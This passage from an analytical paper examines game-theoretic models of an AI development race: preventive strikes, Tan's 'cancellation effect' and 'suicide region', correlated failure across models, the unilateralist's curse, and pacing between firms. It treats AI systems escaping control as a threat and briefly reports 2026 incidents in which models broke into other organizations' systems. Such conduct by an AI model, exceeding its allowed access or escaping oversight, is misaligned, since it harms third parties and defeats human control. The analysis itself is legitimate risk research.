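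Premise 5 concerns preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's AI program before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a builder might escape this danger and see a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing, and the builder would not need to race either. It might keep the project secret, but huge data centers are hard to hide. Or its rivals might not attack because they thought they could still win, but that would require a race too close for anyone to have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner hopes to use for safety.

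Better security does not clearly help. Rivals can keep up with the builder if they can steal its work, but if they cannot, they have more reason to use force.

Deterrence is another possible protection. Karl Mueller, writing in the same Perry World House collection as Fearon, points out that a rival with a motive to attack must also decide that attacking is a good idea. Crippling the extensive American AI industry with missiles or bombs would take a large attack, which US nuclear and conventional forces might well deter. Covert sabotage is harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to blame, though an attack small enough to hide would probably achieve less.

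China might also prefer to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then steal or copy what they had learned and put it to better use. Yet a state that was clearly losing might be willing to attack its rival's AI program even if the rival hit back at its own, because the state that was behind would lose less if both programs were destroyed.

Pruet and colleagues distinguish between gradual and abrupt progress. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind has time to respond and would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a sudden improvement could give its rival a decisive advantage, the country that is behind has a much stronger reason to attack early. Advocates of racing describe this second situation, in which a preventive attack is most likely. A state that gave up its own project would no longer provoke such an attack.

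### Does a larger prize always mean a larger hazard?

The critique works best against people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. Pimpale describes a slower route to military dominance, in which people use cheap AI engineering to build satellites and interceptors. The AI would not need to be capable of defeating a superpower by itself. A misaligned system that designed a country's weapons would be dangerous, but the risk of losing control would not obviously grow as fast as the military advantage.

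Katzke and Futerman consider a gradual route less likely to succeed. Rivals would see the result coming years ahead and could spy on the leader or attack it, and the benefits of gradual progress would spread to other countries. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument, because on the gradual route the main danger to the builder comes from its rivals, as with nuclear weapons, rather than from its own technology.

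The economic gains from AI are also fairly independent of the danger. AI that handles insurance claims or helps design drugs could be worth a great deal of money without being able to overpower anyone.

Even when the prize and the hazard grow together, the result may not favor holding back alone. With Papenhausen's payoffs (a prize of 1, a catastrophe of −9 and a 10% risk), building alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, and a state that holds back while its rival builds does 0.9 worse than if it had built too. If a more powerful technology doubles both the prize and the risk, building alone becomes 0.2 worse than mutual restraint, so the state now has a reason to keep an agreement. But if its rival builds, holding back leaves it 1.6 worse off instead of 0.9, because the rival's victory would be twice as bad for it.

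## Holding back while the rival builds

Premise 5 is that unilateral restraint reduces the danger to whoever holds back. This is true of most hazards, since someone who stays off a mountain cannot fall from it. But if a rival is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a state that holds back may give up the benefits of building one and still suffer the catastrophe.

### The cancellation effect

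David Tan, a finance scholar, turned this worry into a formal model in December 2025 and revised it the following May. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states that are both able to deploy AGI. The leader deploys first, at a cost of *I*, and the follower does not deploy. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

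Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both payoffs include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. Leading is better than following by (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, which is positive when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose deployment lowers a state's payoff by 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. A state that expects its rival to deploy should deploy first if the prize is worth more than 1.25. That threshold is the same whether a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 100 or 1,000.

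The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters. If the chance of safety fell from 80% to 10%, the prize would have to be worth 10 instead of 1.25, because the leader would probably never receive it. If catastrophe were certain, as in Grace's suicide race, no prize would be large enough.

### The suicide region

A state can prefer leading to following and still expect to lose by leading. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires

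*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

The catastrophe does not cancel here, because the alternative is that nobody deploys. Justifying deployment for the two states together requires an even larger prize, because each would suffer *D*.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Prize that triggers deployment | Prize that would justify it for the leader | Prize that would justify it for both states together |
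|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

Tan calls the range between the trigger and the leader's own break-even point the "suicide region". Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe is a loss of 100. The leader expects 8 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for the cost of deployment, which totals −13. The follower expects −20. A state that is sure its rival will deploy therefore does better by deploying first, although both states would be better off, with 0, if neither deployed. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that states in this position treat the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business".

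The region exists whenever the trigger is below the leader's break-even point. As long as the follower's share is less than half, this means that

*D* > *IS* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)).

If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, and any shared catastrophe creates a suicide region. (The condition printed in Tan's second proposition is different and does not follow from the inequality it starts from. It contains *V*, although neither threshold does.)

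A worse catastrophe raises the break-even point without changing the trigger, so the suicide region gets wider. Tan considers this bad news, because states could deploy at a loss over a larger range of prizes. But it also gives reason for hope, because raising the cost of catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 raises the largest prize at which mutual restraint would be stable from 26.25 to 251.25. The game is a stag hunt throughout the suicide region and becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the prize is above the break-even point. In the example with a prize of 10, a state that trusts its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −13 by deploying, so it has no reason to break an agreement.

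Tan nevertheless expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That seems too pessimistic within the suicide region, where the payoffs already favor keeping an agreement that both sides trust. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, whereas the cancellation effect applies to a race already under way, when each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan's model is a serious objection to holding back against a rival who is certain to deploy, but not to a treaty.

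### The contrast with a nuclear first strike

Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff between two states that could each retaliate after an attack. In this comparison, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *V* is the value of doing so, and *D* is the cost of nuclear war. A state that waits simply survives, so its payoff is about 0. Striking first pays only if

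*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With the figures used above, a first strike would have to be worth 26.25 if war meant a loss of 100, and 251.25 if it meant a loss of 1,000. These match the leader's break-even points for AI because the formula is the same when the follower gets no share. If the strike had only a 10% chance of success, the 26.25 would rise to 910. The potential loss from war deters a nuclear attack because a state can avoid that loss by not attacking, but holding back its own AI system would not spare it from a catastrophe caused by a rival's.

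This comparison is between deploying AI and using nuclear weapons, not disarmament. The state that waits in Tan's standoff can do so safely because it still has its missiles. A disarmed state would be more like the AI follower, exposed to whatever its rival did next.

Even so, a state that gives up its nuclear weapons at least ends its own accidents and false alarms and gives its rival less reason to fire in fear, whereas holding back in Tan's AI race leaves the danger of catastrophe unchanged. If the model is right, premise 5 is truer of nuclear weapons than of AI, but the argument for unilateral restraint on AI depends on the opposite.

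### Liability and prize-sharing

A penalty that fell only on the state or company that deployed would not cancel out. Tan suggests that a regulator could require developers to set money aside before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The penalty has to come before any disaster because extinction would leave nobody to collect it.

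If each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, Tan's formula sets the penalty at twice that, or 200. This would raise the trigger from 1.25 to 51.25, which is the prize that would justify deployment for both states together. A penalty of 100 would raise it to 26.25. But the formula applies the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes, a developer without a certificate would lose the money for certain, so a penalty of 40 would be enough to raise the trigger to 51.25.

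Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller penalties would still help, especially against severe accidents that the world would survive. Such penalties would also be easier to impose on companies than on the sovereign states in the model, which have no regulator above them.

Some dangers already act like a penalty because they hurt the builder more than its rival. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had to suspend its training runs. An enemy that wanted to stop an AI program would attack the builder's data centers, and a small group that used AI to seize power would probably do so in the builder's own country. Premise 5 is correct about these dangers, because a state that does not build avoids them. A danger deters a selfish state deciding whether to go first only to the extent that it hurts the state that builds more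 than the one that holds back.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received half of it, going first would bring no advantage and no prize would be large enough to trigger deployment. The share needed to close the suicide region is

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*),

or about 48.8% if a catastrophe costs 100 and 49.9% if it costs 1,000. Smaller shares do much less. Promising the follower 40% would raise the trigger only from 1.25 to 6.25.

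One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, a commitment to distribute part of any extraordinary profits from AI. This might work for money, but military dominance is harder to divide. A state with a decisive advantage could also break its promise, so a rival that expected this would still have reason to deploy first.

Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to adopt remedies like these. Events in 2026 are broadly consistent with that prediction. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. But Amodei's condition for a pause was a verifiable global freeze, which would restrict rivals too, and someone can be alarmed by the danger and still see no benefit in stopping alone.

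### A rival that is further behind

The risk of catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is ready to deploy. Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys a similar system at the same moment, so the follower's payoff includes the same chance of catastrophe as the leader's. (If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it has a further reason to go first.) But if the rival isn't ready, holding back postpones the danger and leaves more time for safety research.

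In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe after τ years of research is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is how fast researchers learn. Suppose ten years of research have raised that chance to 80%. It would reach about 83% after eleven years and 90% after a little over fourteen. If the leader holds back and a slower rival eventually deploys the first system, the leader faces a smaller risk than if it had deployed its own system now.

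With deployment still costing 1 and no share for the follower, the triggers become:

| How long the rival needs | Trigger if catastrophe costs 100 | Trigger if catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One more year | About 5 | About 38 |
| A little over four years | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| It will never deploy | 26.25 | 251.25 |

A delay of one year is enough to make the size of the catastrophe matter again. These figures understate the value of waiting because they leave out the possibility that the state resumes its own program. Roussel and colleagues found a threshold for pausing alone partly because a state that pauses in their model may still finish first, with a perfectly safe system. But the figures are also based on the assumption that safety improves with time alone. A delay may achieve much less if researchers can learn how to control a more powerful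 system only by building it.

Tan accepts that a leader could return to weighing the prize against the catastrophe if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. Near the end of the race, though, monitoring could be dangerous, because a state that learned its rival was close to success might rush out an unsafe system before it lost its chance. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the trailing state has less to fear from losing.

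Whether restraint gains any time depends on who is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, the danger depends only on how far the more advanced system is ahead of safety research, so the firm that is behind adds no danger until it takes the lead.

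In the pattern called pacing, the leading firm stops at some distance beyond what safety research can handle, while a firm that is behind keeps racing. The leader's system remains dangerous during the pause, but less so as safety research catches up. The leader may also benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. If the firm in second place paused instead, the danger would not immediately change, because the leader's system would be just as advanced as before.

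Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for a leader with a long lead than for a follower or for one of two equal rivals. Even the leader benefits only until the rival catches up, which may be soon if espionage makes leads as short as Rendall and colleagues suspect.

### One dangerous system or two

Tan also assumes that only the first system matters. This assumption goes back at least to the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the chance of disaster in that model depends only on the winner's safety precautions. But if the loser later deploys a system that could also escape control, a state can reduce the danger by not building one, even if its rival does.

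In the earlier example, winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9. The winner has a 20% chance of losing control, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A state whose rival builds can expect −1.8 if it builds too and −2.6 if it holds back.

Now suppose each system independently has a 20% chance of escaping control. If both states build, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the state is then as likely to win as to lose, for an average of 0. The chance of catastrophe is 36%, so building is worth −3.24. Holding back is still worth −2.6, because the rival's system is then the only one.

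| State's choice when the rival builds | Only the winner's system is dangerous | Each system is an independent danger |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1.8 | −3.24 |
| Hold back | −2.6 | −2.6 |

Holding back is the worse choice in the middle column and the better one in the right-hand column, though both columns have the same payoffs and the same risk from each system. They differ only in whether a second system can destroy a world that has survived the first.

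If the rival's system escapes control, the state gets −9 whatever it does, so only cases in which the rival's system is safe affect the choice. In those cases, holding back is worth −1. Building is worth 0 on average if the state's own system is also safe and −9 if it is not, so at a risk of *q* it is worth −9*q*. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

With these payoffs, a state loses by building alone if the risk is above 10%, and above 11% it does better to hold back even if the rival builds. The game is therefore a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. If the dangers from separate systems were independent, almost any risk high enough to justify an agreement would also justify unilateral restraint.

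This result is weaker the more a side fears losing. If losing the race is worth −3 instead of −1, holding back alone is the better choice only when the risk from each system is above 25%. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, no risk below 100% is enough to make holding back alone the better choice.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a more detailed model of two states racing to deploy technologies that endanger them both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the states are highly hostile and the one behind is fairly close to the leader, it is willing to use the technology while still behind, despite the risk.

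The table is based on the assumption that the loser finishes its own system after losing. If each state would stop as soon as the other had won, only the winner's system would run, and building would be worth −1.8 again. A winner with a decisive advantage could also force the loser to stop. People who expect such an advantage therefore have two reasons to reject unilateral restraint: defeat would be terrible, and a second system would probably be stopped before it could do any harm.

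If winning the race brings no decisive advantage, losing it is easier to bear and a second system is more likely to make a difference. Both points favor holding back. But it is then harder to see how one runaway system could ruin every country, since defenses that could withstand a rival's superintelligence might also withstand one that had escaped. The case for unilateral restraint is strongest in the middle cases, where a loss of control would be disastrous for everyone but a successful rival could not dictate terms.

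The model by Abraham and colleagues has the same weak point as Tan's, and they acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty countries created more danger than one. In the earlier example, a country gained 16 by hurrying when its rival did. If its own haste added more than 16 to its expected losses, it would do better to go slowly.

With more rivals, restraint can be rational for a state and still do little to prevent catastrophe. Suppose five rivals build, each system has an independent 20% risk of causing catastrophe, and every builder has an equal chance of winning. The state's expected payoff is then −6.38 if it holds back and −6.82 if it builds, so it does better by holding back. But its restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 74% to 67%.

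### Systems that fail together

The 36% risk in the two-state example assumes that the systems fail independently. Suppose both states use similar methods and their systems would escape control for the same reasons. If the rival's system is safe, the state's own is probably safe too. If the rival's escapes, there may be no one left for a second escape to harm. The second system adds little danger in either case, so the cancellation returns.

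If each system has a 20% risk of failing, holding back is better as long as the chance that one fails if the other does is below 56%. That chance is 20% if the systems are independent and 100% if they always fail together. In that last case, building is worth −1.8, the same as when only the winner's system is dangerous.

Nobody has measured this for loss of control, but researchers have studied whether language models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, and that question difficulty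 explained little of this.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may be responsible. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, however, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will usually surprise the others.

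These findings are a reason not to assume that two rivals' systems will fail independently just because each rival built its own. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting the companies behind a group of models may overstate how different the models are. But a wrong answer on a test is very different from an escape. The 60% figure also cannot be compared directly with the 56% threshold, because the figure describes how often two models fail in the same way when both fail, while the threshold depends on how often one fails when the other does.

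Safety methods may also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. It covers only a sample of techniques and does not settle the question, but it recommends that researchers prioritize techniques that are unlikely to fail under the same conditions as the leading ones. If two rivals relied on the same technique and it stopped working at some level of capability, both could lose control of their systems at about that level. Theft would make this more likely, since a state that copied its rival's system would also copy the hidden faults.

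The incidents of 2026 suggest both shared and separate causes. Another company might have avoided Anthropic's configuration error or the gaps in OpenAI's test environment, but models from both companies went on to break into other organizations' systems, which suggests that they shared some dangerous tendencies. A state would make itself safer by not building a second system if a catastrophe came mainly from one developer's mistakes, but it would gain very little safety if the main cause were a flaw in the methods that every developer uses.

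## Whether the more careful builder should go first

If one rival is more careful than the other, the shared hazard can be a reason for the careful one to build. If it stays out of the race, it leaves the work to a careless developer and suffers from that developer's mistakes. So if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, everyone may be safer if the most careful party does it first.

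Some AI companies defend their own work this way. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave, the company acknowledges that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. Tan finds similar reasoning at other companies. Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman has described US-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian versions.

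### An incentive that grows with the danger

In Tan's basic model, the risk of catastrophe cancels out because it is the same whoever deploys. It no longer cancels completely if a state thinks its own system has a better chance of being safe (π_self) than its rival's (π_rival). If the follower gets no share of the prize, going first is better than following by

π_self*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

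The last term is the loss from a catastrophe times the difference in safety, and Tan calls it the "saviour premium". Suppose each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, deployment costs 1, and one state's system has an 80% chance of being safe while its rival's has a 70% chance. The premium is then 10. Even if the prize is worth nothing, the safer state expects −21 from deploying and −30 from letting its rival deploy, so it should go first. If a catastrophe would lose each state 1,000, a safety advantage of a tenth of a percentage point would offset the cost of deployment.

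Premise 3 was that a danger to the builder makes building less attractive, but here a worse catastrophe makes going first more attractive. Tan concludes that the people most worried about extinction and their rivals' carelessness have the strongest incentive to race. Tan calls this incentive a moral imperative, but a selfish state would have it too, because *D* is the state's own loss.

If the less careful state accepts that its own system is less safe, its premium is −10, and it should go first only if the prize is worth more than about 15.7, compared with 1.4 if the two systems were equally safe. Two states that agreed about which of them was safer might therefore let that one lead. But if each thinks it has the ten-point advantage, each has a reason to hurry, and at least one of them is wrong, just as Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI cannot all be the most careful developer.

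Greater care is also no argument against an agreement, because both −21 and −30 are much worse than the 0 that each state would get if neither deployed. Anthropic's position is consistent on this point. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the company as urging its rivals to pursue AI arms control.

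### Would the rival really build?

Anthropic's bet depends on whether powerful AI "is coming regardless". If we ignore the prize and the cost of deployment, a careful developer reduces the danger by going first only if its own risk is smaller than its rival's risk multiplied by the chance that the rival will build. The table shows how likely the rival must be to build for this to hold when the careful developer's risk is ten points lower.

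| Chance that the careful developer's system is safe | Chance that the rival's system is safe | How likely the rival must be to build |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 9% |
| 80% | 70% | 67% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% |

The saviour premium is the same in all three rows, but only a developer that is very safe in absolute terms can justify going first against a rival that probably won't build. Grace makes a related point, that winning is futile for the more safety-minded side if it cannot make its AI safe enough to survive.

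The scholar Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity also threatens every state's survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may still accept such a threat to avoid a more likely danger to itself. In their example, described earlier, the United States builds because it sees a 10% risk of losing control if it does and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not.

In the example, the United States fears a Chinese victory so much that it would build even if it expected a Chinese system to be perfectly safe, so the example does not show that the more careful builder should go first. If the United States cared only about loss of control, holding back would be riskier than building only if a Chinese system had more than a 50% chance of escaping, five times the chance for an American system.

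Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, judging by its public words and behavior. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race was constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in policies that favor competition. If Americans act on this story, China may feel compelled to race. Public behavior is weak evidence about a secret program. But the doubt matters, because to justify going first, a state with an 80% chance of safety would need to be at least 67% sure that its rival would build.

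The assumption is much safer for a company, because its competitors are openly building more capable systems. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that only well-resourced states that control data centers and chip factories could build the first superintelligence, few of those projects could compete at the frontier.

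The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a similar assumption. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), he realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

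### Can a developer tell that it is safer?

Who should go first can depend on a small difference in safety that nobody can measure. Developers have no reliable estimate of their own chance of losing control of their AI, and they know even less about their competitors' methods. A company also has a financial reason to believe it is the more careful builder, because that belief lets it keep building. Grace asks how confident any responsible person can be in their own judgment that building is safe when the typical AI researcher thinks AI might cause human extinction.

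Developers can wrongly go ahead with a harmful project even if they care only about the common good. In the model of the unilateralist's curse by Bostrom and colleagues, several people can each carry out a project, and each does so if they estimate that its value is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the estimates contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

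Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of this curse, but the two are different. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, whereas the argument from greater care is that it matters who builds AI. The world may be better off if a developer that really is safer goes first, provided its rivals would otherwise build. But the curse still applies to how the leader gets chosen. If developers go first because they think they are the safest, the one that goes first will often be the one that most overestimates its own safety.

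One remedy is to ask how far to trust an estimate if everyone else's is lower. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the value to be above 0, but if four people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 1. Likewise, a developer that thinks it is slightly safer than three competitors should assume that it is probably wrong.

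Another remedy is a majority vote among those able to act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a vote may be biased, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among the leading AI companies, for example, would leave out everyone who decided not to start an AI company because of the danger.

### What racing does to caution

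A developer that starts out safer may not stay that way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a model to show how competition can make a team less cautious. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the probability that this AI is safe equals the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

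Each team cuts its precautions until a better chance of winning is no longer worth the added risk. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams both take every precaution, while five teams each choose 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same values when teams know more about capabilities.

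| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then likely to be strong enough to be careful and still win. Information can be dangerous because a weak team may learn that it must take risks to win, or a leading team that a rival is close behind. Reducing hostility, *e*, from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster with five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%.

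The 80% in Tan's formula may describe how safe a developer would be if it did not have to hurry. The older model assumes that all teams have the same motives, so it cannot show how an unusually principled team would behave. But a team that refused to cut its precautions would win less often. Rendall and colleagues note that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, which makes it hard for the most careful developer to also be first.

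Tan argues that competition is eroding safety. As evidence, Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. This one decision shows that a company can reorganize its safety work during the AI race, but it does not show how safe OpenAI's systems became.

A careful developer that joins the race can also make its rivals less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows its own or any other team's capability, adding a third team to the two in the example lowers every team's safety from 1 to 0.67. The newcomer may also make everyone hurry. In Tan's model, where safety improves with research time, a developer that would reach 80% safety after ten years would reach only 70% after seven and a half. If joining the race made it deploy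 two and a half years earlier, its system would be no safer than the 70% system it had hoped to forestall.

### Would it use its lead for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to do extra safety work at the critical moment. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When every team's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, the leader takes every precaution if *e* is 0.5 but only half of them if *e* is 1, because a more hostile rival will take greater risks to overtake it. A lead can therefore make room for safety, but it makes less room in the kind of bitter rivalry that Aschenbrenner describes.

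The leader must also want to use its lead this way. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Companies can also change their minds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A state that relies on being more careful than its rivals is therefore also betting that whoever is in charge when the lead becomes valuable will make safety a priority.

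### After the careful builder succeeds

Tan's game ends when one side deploys, so a careful state that goes first never has to face its rival's riskier system. In reality, the rival might deploy later. Suppose the careful state's system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 30% risk, and the two fail independently. If both deploy, the chance of catastrophe is 44%, compared with 30% if the careful state stays out. Going first would reduce the danger only if it cut the risk from the rival's later system from 30% to below 12.5%.

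A safe superintelligence might achieve that by helping the rival fix its system, by building defenses against that system, or by giving its owner the power to shut the rival's project down. But a careful state might help its rival without building a superintelligence itself. As in Grace's spreadsheet model, it could put its effort into safety research that also helps the other side. If the rival adopted the results and also reached 80%, the saviour premium would disappear.

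Grace imagines an opponent replying that the other side might ignore the research and might have worse values. The worry about values is a reason to fear losing the race, but it has nothing to do with which builder is more careful. The worry that a rival would ignore the research is more serious. Some people also think the most useful safety work is possible only shortly before dangerous AI arrives. If so, a developer far behind the frontier might have little to share, but that would be a better reason to keep up with the frontier than to deploy first.

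### The nuclear comparison

A careful state has no similar reason to build nuclear weapons. Guarding its warheads well and training its crews properly makes its own weapons less likely to go off by accident, but doesn't make its rival's any safer. Its weapons add to the rival's rather than replacing them, so there are more that could explode by accident. They may also make the rival more likely to launch by mistake, because it now has a first strike to fear.

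Someone can still argue for building the bomb before an enemy does, as Rotblat did. He feared that Germany would use a bomb deliberately, and an American bomb might have deterred that, but deterrence can't prevent an accident in an enemy's stockpile.

To prevent a rival's accident, a careful AI developer may need enough power to stop the rival by force if it refuses help making its system safe. The rival would then have the same reason to fear that developer as one that wanted to dominate it.

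## Whether a rival would follow

In most of the models so far, each side decides once, without seeing what the other does. In practice, a state would hold back for months or years, and its rival could watch and respond. If the rival responds by stopping too, holding back first can be worthwhile, even for a state that would lose by holding back while its rival kept building.

If AI endangers the state that builds it as well as others, a rival has its own reason to stop. A rival that keeps building after another state stops may gain the technology's benefits, but it also risks a catastrophe of its own making. Unilateral nuclear disarmament, by contrast, gives a rival an opportunity to coerce the state that disarmed.

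Papenhausen's payoffs, which make catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, show how one state's restraint could lead a rival to hold back too. At a 20% risk of losing control, a rival that sees the state hold back gets 0 by doing the same and −1 by building, so it follows. If the state builds, the rival does better by building too, and each gets −1.8. A state that can make its restraint visible and hard to reverse should therefore hold back first. At a 5% risk, the rival would respond to restraint by building, because it would get 0.5 instead of 0, and the state would get −1.4.

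The rival acts on its own estimate of the risk, which the state can only guess. Suppose the state believes the risk is 20% but doesn't know whether its rival agrees. If the state holds back and the rival builds anyway, the state gets −2.6, compared with −1.8 if both build. Holding back first is the better choice if the rival is more than about 31% likely to follow. When neither side could see the other's choice, the state needed to be 44% confident that the rival would hold back.

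A rival might also copy safety methods without slowing down. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states have the same incentive to share solutions to AI alignment, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The Cold War example also shows that nuclear rivals treated some dangers as shared.

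### A race in which each side can respond

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh described earlier, two firms watch each other and choose speeds from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

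Until then, a firm that advances at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they run no risk.

The simplest case is one in which the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Compared with pacing together, racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of profits and costs λ in risk. Both firms therefore prefer to pace together if

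λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

A firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that always races faces a different calculation. If it slows to the speed of safety research, it avoids the risk for a while but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, because its rival doesn't slow down with it. Slowing down pays only if

λ > (1 − *g*)α.

Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30%, and safety research moves at half its full speed. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 20%.

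| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety research | Stable pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | The extra profit is worth more to each firm than the risk |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing | Each firm wants to do what its rival does |
| Above 20% | Pacing | A firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. In the top row, the firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may leave people outside the firms much worse off, but in this model a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

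In one of their middle-range examples, a firm has a small lead and is level with safety research. If it races, it can expect 0.345 times its current profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader resumes racing and can expect 0.340 times its current profit. If the rival slows down after catching up, the leader can expect about 0.370 times. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 17% chance of following.

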